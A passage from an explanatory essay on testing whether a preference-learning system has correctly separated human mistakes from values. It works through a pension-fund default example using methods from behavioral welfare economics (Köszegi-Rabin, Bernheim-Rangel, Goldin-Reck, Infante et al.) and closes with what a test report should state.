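| Explain the fees and ask again | Keeps the high-fee fund | Switches | Keeps the high-fee fund | The employee believes the explanation, and it changes nothing else |
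| Offer bets on which fund will grow more | Backs the low-fee fund | Backs the high-fee fund | No clear prediction | A prize is worth the same whichever fund does better |
| Make the low-fee fund the default | Switches back to the high-fee fund | Switches back to the high-fee fund | Stays in the low-fee fund | The employee doesn't read the default as advice, and switching is easy |
| Refit the same choices with a human model that includes defaults | No better fit | No better fit | Better fit, if the default has varied | The tester's list of models includes the right one |
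| Ask which choice the employee endorses | The high-fee fund | The high-fee fund, until they learn the facts | The low-fee fund, or no opinion | People endorse what they value |

Explaining the fees separates the false belief from the other two explanations, and changing the default does the same for default-following. Together, the two tests can distinguish all three explanations if the assumptions hold, but someone who favors any one of them can usually defend it by rejecting an assumption.

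Suppose the employee switches after reading a letter about the fees. The default may still have caused the original choice, because any letter about the funds might have made the employee stop and choose. The tester can check this by sending other employees a letter that asks them to choose but doesn't explain the fees. It's also possible that the employee valued the brand and the letter changed their values, for instance by making them feel foolish for paying for a name. This is harder to rule out, because an explanation clear enough to correct the belief may also make money seem more important. If the employee doesn't switch, the false belief is still a possible cause, because they may not have trusted the letter.

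Bets can measure the belief without changing it. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, describe a procedure that asks the employee for a number q between 0 and 1, and then draws another number r at random from the same range. If r is below q, the employee is betting on the high-fee fund, and wins $1 with probability 1 − r if that fund grows more after fees. Otherwise they are betting against it, and win $1 with probability r if it doesn't. If p is their belief that the high-fee fund will grow more, betting on it is better when

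p · (1 − r) > (1 − p) · r

which simplifies to p > r. The employee therefore does best by setting q equal to p. Since the two funds hold the same shares, the one with the higher fee can't grow more, and a q of 0.7 would reveal a large mistake.

A defender of the brand explanation could say that the employee enjoys backing a favourite company, as football fans enjoy betting on their own team. They could also accept that the belief is false but argue that the employee would choose the famous name anyway. A test can show that the employee holds a false belief without showing that the belief caused the choice. To show the cause, the tester also has to see whether the choice changes when the belief does.

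Suppose the plan makes the low-fee fund the default and the employee stays in it. They may just be following the default, or they may have taken it as a sign that their employer thinks the low-fee fund is better, in which case the change corrected their belief. They may also like the famous brand a little, but not enough to fill in a form. In that case they still have a preference for the brand, and the test shows only that it is weaker than the inconvenience of switching.

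Causes can also combine. An employee who follows the default may also believe that higher fees buy higher returns. The letter alone would not change their choice, because they don't act on their beliefs about funds. If the plan only removed the default, they would still choose the high-fee fund, now because of that belief. To find this out, the tester has to change the default and the belief together as well as separately.

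### Changing the human model but not the data

A tester can refit the learner without running a new experiment. Suppose that the employee follows the default without looking in a fraction α of years, and otherwise chooses the high-fee fund with probability p, given by the Boltzmann formula. While the high-fee fund is the default, they end up in it with probability

α + (1 − α) · p

The employee's record of nine years in ten fits several combinations of α and p equally well, so the inferred preference depends entirely on the choice of α. If beta is 1, an α of 0 and a p of 0.9 put the high-fee fund 2.2 points ahead. An α of 0.8 and a p of 0.5 make the two funds equally good, and an α of 0.85 and a p of one third put the low-fee fund 0.7 points ahead.

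This test shows how much a conclusion depends on the human model, and it takes almost no effort. It can't show which model is right unless the default has varied. If similar employees choose the high-fee fund 90% of the time when it is the default and 10% of the time when it isn't, α must be 0.8, the difference between the two rates, and p must be 0.5.

Even then, values could explain the choices if employees like doing what their employer suggests and this is worth 2.2 points to them. With the two funds otherwise equal, the Boltzmann formula would also give 90% under one default and 10% under the other. The two accounts differ in whether following the default is a lapse or something the employee wants.

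### Asking which choice a person endorses

The employee could settle that question by saying which choice they stand by. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) used a version of this test in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They gave people an incentive to report which general rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers let them reconsider. Many people revised their choices to fit the rule.

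This is better evidence of a mistake than an outsider's opinion, because the standard comes from the person who made the choice. But people could have kept the choices and dropped the rule, and pointing out a conflict may itself suggest which to give up.

Endorsement also depends on beliefs. An employee who thinks higher fees bring higher returns will sincerely endorse the high-fee fund, so the tester should ask again after explaining the fees. An employee who has followed the default for ten years may defend it to avoid admitting they weren't paying attention. If an employee endorses the low-fee fund, someone who favors the brand explanation can say the employee gave the answer that sounded prudent.

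### Where the normative assumption could come from

These replies can continue indefinitely because any values are compatible with any behaviour. The tester has to stop somewhere, and several researchers have proposed stopping points.

In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong proposes using people's shared judgements about mistakes, which the chocolate sales illustrate. Armstrong takes this agreement as a sign that people have similar internal models of one another. A learner that acquired those models could apply them to cases that nobody had labelled. The proposal is attractive because it uses an everyday skill and doesn't require a complete theory of rationality, which philosophers and economists have failed to agree on.

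Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that complicates the proposal. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect how people assess their own values. A learner trained on such judgements would reflect the culture and circumstances of the people who supplied them. In the fund case, observers who also believe that fees buy returns would see no mistake. The proposal therefore looks most useful where people from different backgrounds agree and still agree after learning the relevant facts.

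Köszegi and Rabin start from a weaker assumption, often little more than that people prefer more money to less. If someone's bets then reveal a mistaken belief, the researcher looks for a general theory of the mistake and uses it to interpret the person's other choices.

For example, suppose a fair coin has come up heads six times in a row. Someone can bet on tails, which pays $1 with probability 0.45 if correct, or on heads, which pays $1 with probability 0.55 if correct. If they bet on tails, they must think tails has a probability of at least 0.55, which suggests the gambler's fallacy. After another six heads, the same person asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, they ask for blueberries on heads and huckleberries on tails. A researcher who knows about the fallacy can conclude that they prefer blueberries, because they keep assigning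 blueberries to the outcome they think more likely. If the researcher instead assumes that the person simply likes to bet on changes, these choices give no evidence about which berry they prefer.

The same reasoning suggests another test for the fund case. The tester looks for a second famous fund, one that the employee expects to grow less than its rivals. If the employee avoids it, they seem to care about growth, and their preference for the first famous fund probably came from the false belief about fees.

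Köszegi and Rabin accept that a defender of rationality can always explain the same behaviour by tastes instead of mistakes. For example, people might enjoy betting on tails after heads and on heads after tails, and be indifferent when they have seen no flips. In their earlier *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), they answer that a theory of mistakes is better because it predicts behaviour in advance, whereas the defender has to add a new taste after each result. This reply is strong for coins, where such tastes are absurd, but weaker for brands, because many people do like famous names.

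They also argue that economists who never allow for mistakes rely on assumptions that choices can't confirm. Their extreme example is a person who always picks cake over a painful death. Such a person might still prefer death to cake when somebody else imposes the outcome. No choice could show this, because if the person chose, the outcome would no longer be imposed. Everyone rejects this possibility, but they do so from common sense rather than from evidence about behaviour.

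In a more realistic example from the 2007 paper, someone would be happier with no sweets in the house but never gets rid of them. They may wrongly expect to resist the sweets, or they may find it humiliating to admit that they can't. Only the first explanation involves a mistake, but simple choices are consistent with both.

### Respecting every choice

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) avoid inferring what lies behind a choice. Roughly, they count option x as better than option y for a person if the person never chooses y when x is available. Under weak assumptions, these rankings contain no cycles. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling what people choose. According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the main advantage of the approach is that it needs no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying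 objectives.

The criterion would rule out a third fund that held the same shares, had no famous name and charged 2%, provided the employee never chose it when one of the other two was available. But if they take the high-fee fund under one default and the low-fee fund under the other, the criterion doesn't rank those two. A learner that followed it would have to report that it can't determine which is better for the employee. That output would be accurate and would have prevented the bad recommendation, but it would leave the employee without advice when they most need it.

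Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow refinements, which exclude some choices before the criterion is applied. If the tester ignores choices that employees make before they understand the fees, the remaining choices may all favour the low-fee fund. Ignoring those choices is a normative assumption, though a modest one that the tester can state in a sentence.

*A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) instead assumes that mistakes caused by cognitive limits disappear once a person has experienced the options. This seems reasonable for chocolate but less so for funds, because a saver who never sees the other fund's balance may not notice the effect of a 1% fee even after 30 years. The assumption also fails for the café visitor with confirmation bias, who misperceives the experience itself.

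### People whose choices do not change with the default

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to learn something about preferences even when each person makes only one choice. They call a detail such as the default a frame, and make four assumptions. For the two funds, these are:

1. The default doesn't affect which fund an employee prefers.
2. The employees who get one default would, as a group, choose in the same way as those who get the other. Random assignment ensures this.
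3. Anyone who would choose the same fund under both defaults prefers that fund.
4. The default only ever pulls people towards it.

Suppose 70% of employees end up in the high-fee fund when it is the default, and 20% when the low-fee fund is. By the fourth assumption, those 20% chose against the default and would also have the high-fee fund if it were the default. Similarly, the 30% who leave a high-fee default for the low-fee fund would have the low-fee fund either way. So 20% + 30% = 50% of employees are consistent, and the other 50% take whatever they are given. Among the consistent employees, the share who prefer the high-fee fund is

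20% / (20% + 30%) = 40%

The tester doesn't need to identify which individuals are consistent. But this figure doesn't show what the other half want. The share of all employees who prefer the high-fee fund could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the other half prefer it, to 70%, if all of them do.

The fourth assumption fails if some employees distrust their employer and reject whatever it suggests. If 10% do this, they are counted in both the 20% and the 30%, which leaves 10% who consistently choose the high-fee fund and 20% who consistently choose the low-fee one. The share of consistent choosers who choose the high-fee fund is then one third instead of 40%. With no limit on the number of employees who reject the suggestion, the share of all employees who prefer the high-fee fund could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. Goldin and Reck point out that a majority could choose one option under each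 frame while a majority prefers the other.

The tester can estimate the preferences of employees who follow the default from those of similar employees who don't. Suppose half the workforce has invested before. Among experienced investors, 50% hold the high-fee fund when it is the default and 10% when it isn't. Among novices, 90% and 30% do. These average to the same 70% and 20%, but the share of consistent employees who prefer the high-fee fund is 10/60, or 17%, among experienced investors and 30/40, or 75%, among novices. If default-followers have the same preferences as consistent employees with the same experience, about 46% of the whole workforce prefers the high-fee fund. This is higher than the 40% among consistent employees because novices are more likely to follow the default, so they are underrepresented in that group.

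That extra assumption can fail. A person with a strong preference has more reason to reject an unwelcome default, so even within each group, employees who follow the default may care less or have different tastes. Goldin and Reck suggest looking for something, such as time pressure, that makes people more likely to follow the default without changing what they want. If a tight deadline reduced the 20% to 14% and the 30% to 26%, the deadline would have turned 10% of employees into default-followers. Six in ten of them would prefer the high-fee fund, which would suggest that default-followers are more likely to prefer it than consistent employees are.

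Goldin and Reck applied their method to real pension data, where the frame was whether employees had to opt in or opt out. A sizable majority of the consistent employees preferred to enrol, and employees more sensitive to the default tended to prefer enrolment more strongly. They conclude that, under plausible assumptions, most employees wanted to enrol, although those likely to leave the firm within two years disproportionately did not.

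For the fund case, the main weakness is the third assumption. An employee who believes that fees buy returns will choose the high-fee fund under both defaults, so the method counts a mistake as a preference. Goldin and Reck acknowledge this type of failure with an example of people who are too impatient whichever option is the default. They suggest observing choices with and without the second bias as well. Here, the tester could send half the employees in each group a letter that explains the fees:

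| Letter | In the high-fee fund when it is the default | In the high-fee fund when it is not | Share of consistent employees who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Explains the fees | 58% | 8% | 16% |

If the letter only corrects beliefs, 12% of all employees choose the high-fee fund because of a false belief and 8% choose it for some other reason, such as the brand. Of every 70 employees who hold the fund when it is the default, 50 (about 71%) are following the default, 12 (17%) have the false belief and 8 (11%) like the fund for another reason. A learner that inferred a strong preference from holding the fund would be wrong about most of these people, though some of those following the default may like the brand too.

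### The view that no preference lies underneath

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) questions whether removing a bias reveals a true preference. Many economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those errors. The paper argues that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that neither psychology nor philosophy gives us reason to believe such an agent exists.

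In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

They also imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit at a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he can't calculate how much pleasure a given gain in health is worth, so he may find that neither option is better overall. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whichever is more prominent. Infante and colleagues argue that taking it would not violate any principle of sound reasoning.

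If so, correcting Joe's reasoning would not produce a stable preference. Even if we insist that a rational person must always have a complete ranking, one that the imaginary SuperReasoner invents to meet that requirement is hardly a preference Joe already had.

This argument also applies to endorsement. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the inconsistent answers to the Allais paradox when he first saw it. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets, decided that his second answer had been wrong, and wrote that he seemed to have "corrected an error". Infante and colleagues reply that Savage found a third way to look at the problem and trusted his reaction to it. If he had reflected differently, he might have changed his first answer instead.

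*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that the approach doesn't need an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, a corrected preference can be a standard for a person's attitudes even if no hidden mechanism already follows it. The experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck gives this reply some support, because many people wanted their choices to fit together and changed them when they conflicted. But several sets of preferences may be equally coherent. The employee, for example, could become consistent by always choosing the high-fee fund or by never choosing it.

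Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes. They think it is reasonable to assume that customers would rather pay less when energy companies sell exactly the same product at different prices, even though many customers fail to choose the cheapest. The choice between the two funds is similar, because almost anyone would agree that an employee who wants only money makes a mistake by paying 1% for shares they could hold for 0.1%. The denial of inner preferences is more convincing for the brand, because there may be no fact about how many dollars a familiar name is worth to an employee who has never thought about it.

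Part of Goldin and Reck's method holds up despite the criticism. They note that a researcher who thinks inconsistent people have no relevant preferences can stop at the result for the consistent ones. In the example, the researcher would report that 40% of the consistent employees choose the high-fee fund, without guessing what the inconsistent half would want.

If Infante and colleagues are right, no true reward function exists in cases like Joe's, so a tester can't compute regret under one. The tester can still measure how far the default moves people's choices (50 percentage points in the fund example), check whether people's beliefs about the fees are correct, and test whether the learner predicts what people will do under a default it wasn't trained on.

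The tester can also check whether the learner detects when its advice depends on how the choice was framed. A shopping assistant that learned a mug's value from students selling mugs would buy another for $5, but one that learned from students choosing between a mug and money would not. A good assistant would buy at $2, refuse at $9 and ask the student at prices in between.

Designers may still want a single reward function because their software needs one. Infante and colleagues don't object to adjusting someone's choices to fit a consistent model, as long as nobody claims to have discovered what the person really wanted. They compare this to an economist who has to assign one home address to a worker who has two. A tester could judge such a reward function by whether people are content with the results, but that wouldn't show that the learner had recovered their values.

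### What a test report should state

The report should include the rival hypotheses that the tester wrote down in advance, and each should be specific enough that the data can count against it. For example, "The learner misread a bias" is too vague, but "Employees hold the high-fee fund because they believe that higher fees bring higher returns, and will leave it after reading the letter" is specific enough.

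The report should then state the normative assumption specifically enough that a reader could reject it. In the fund case, the assumption might be that a choice counts as a mistake if the employee would reverse it after learning that the two funds hold the same shares. Someone who thinks the letter changes values as well as beliefs can then see exactly where they disagree. The report should also identify whose judgement the assumption relies on, such as that of the employees, a panel of observers or the tester.

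Readers also need to know whether the default varied in the learner's data, because this determines how much of the failure to attribute to the data and how much to the human model. The report should also include the range of values inferred by refitting the same data with other plausible human models. For the employee in the opening example, the range runs from 2.2 points in favour of the high-fee fund to at least 0.7 points against it.

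Finally, the report should list the explanations that the tests did not rule out. After the letter and the change of default, a tester might write that 12% of employees appear to choose the high-fee fund because of a false belief, unless the letter also made them care more about money. The 8% who still choose it may value the brand or may not have believed the letter. The 50% who follow the default may be inattentive, take the default as advice, or have no preference between the funds.
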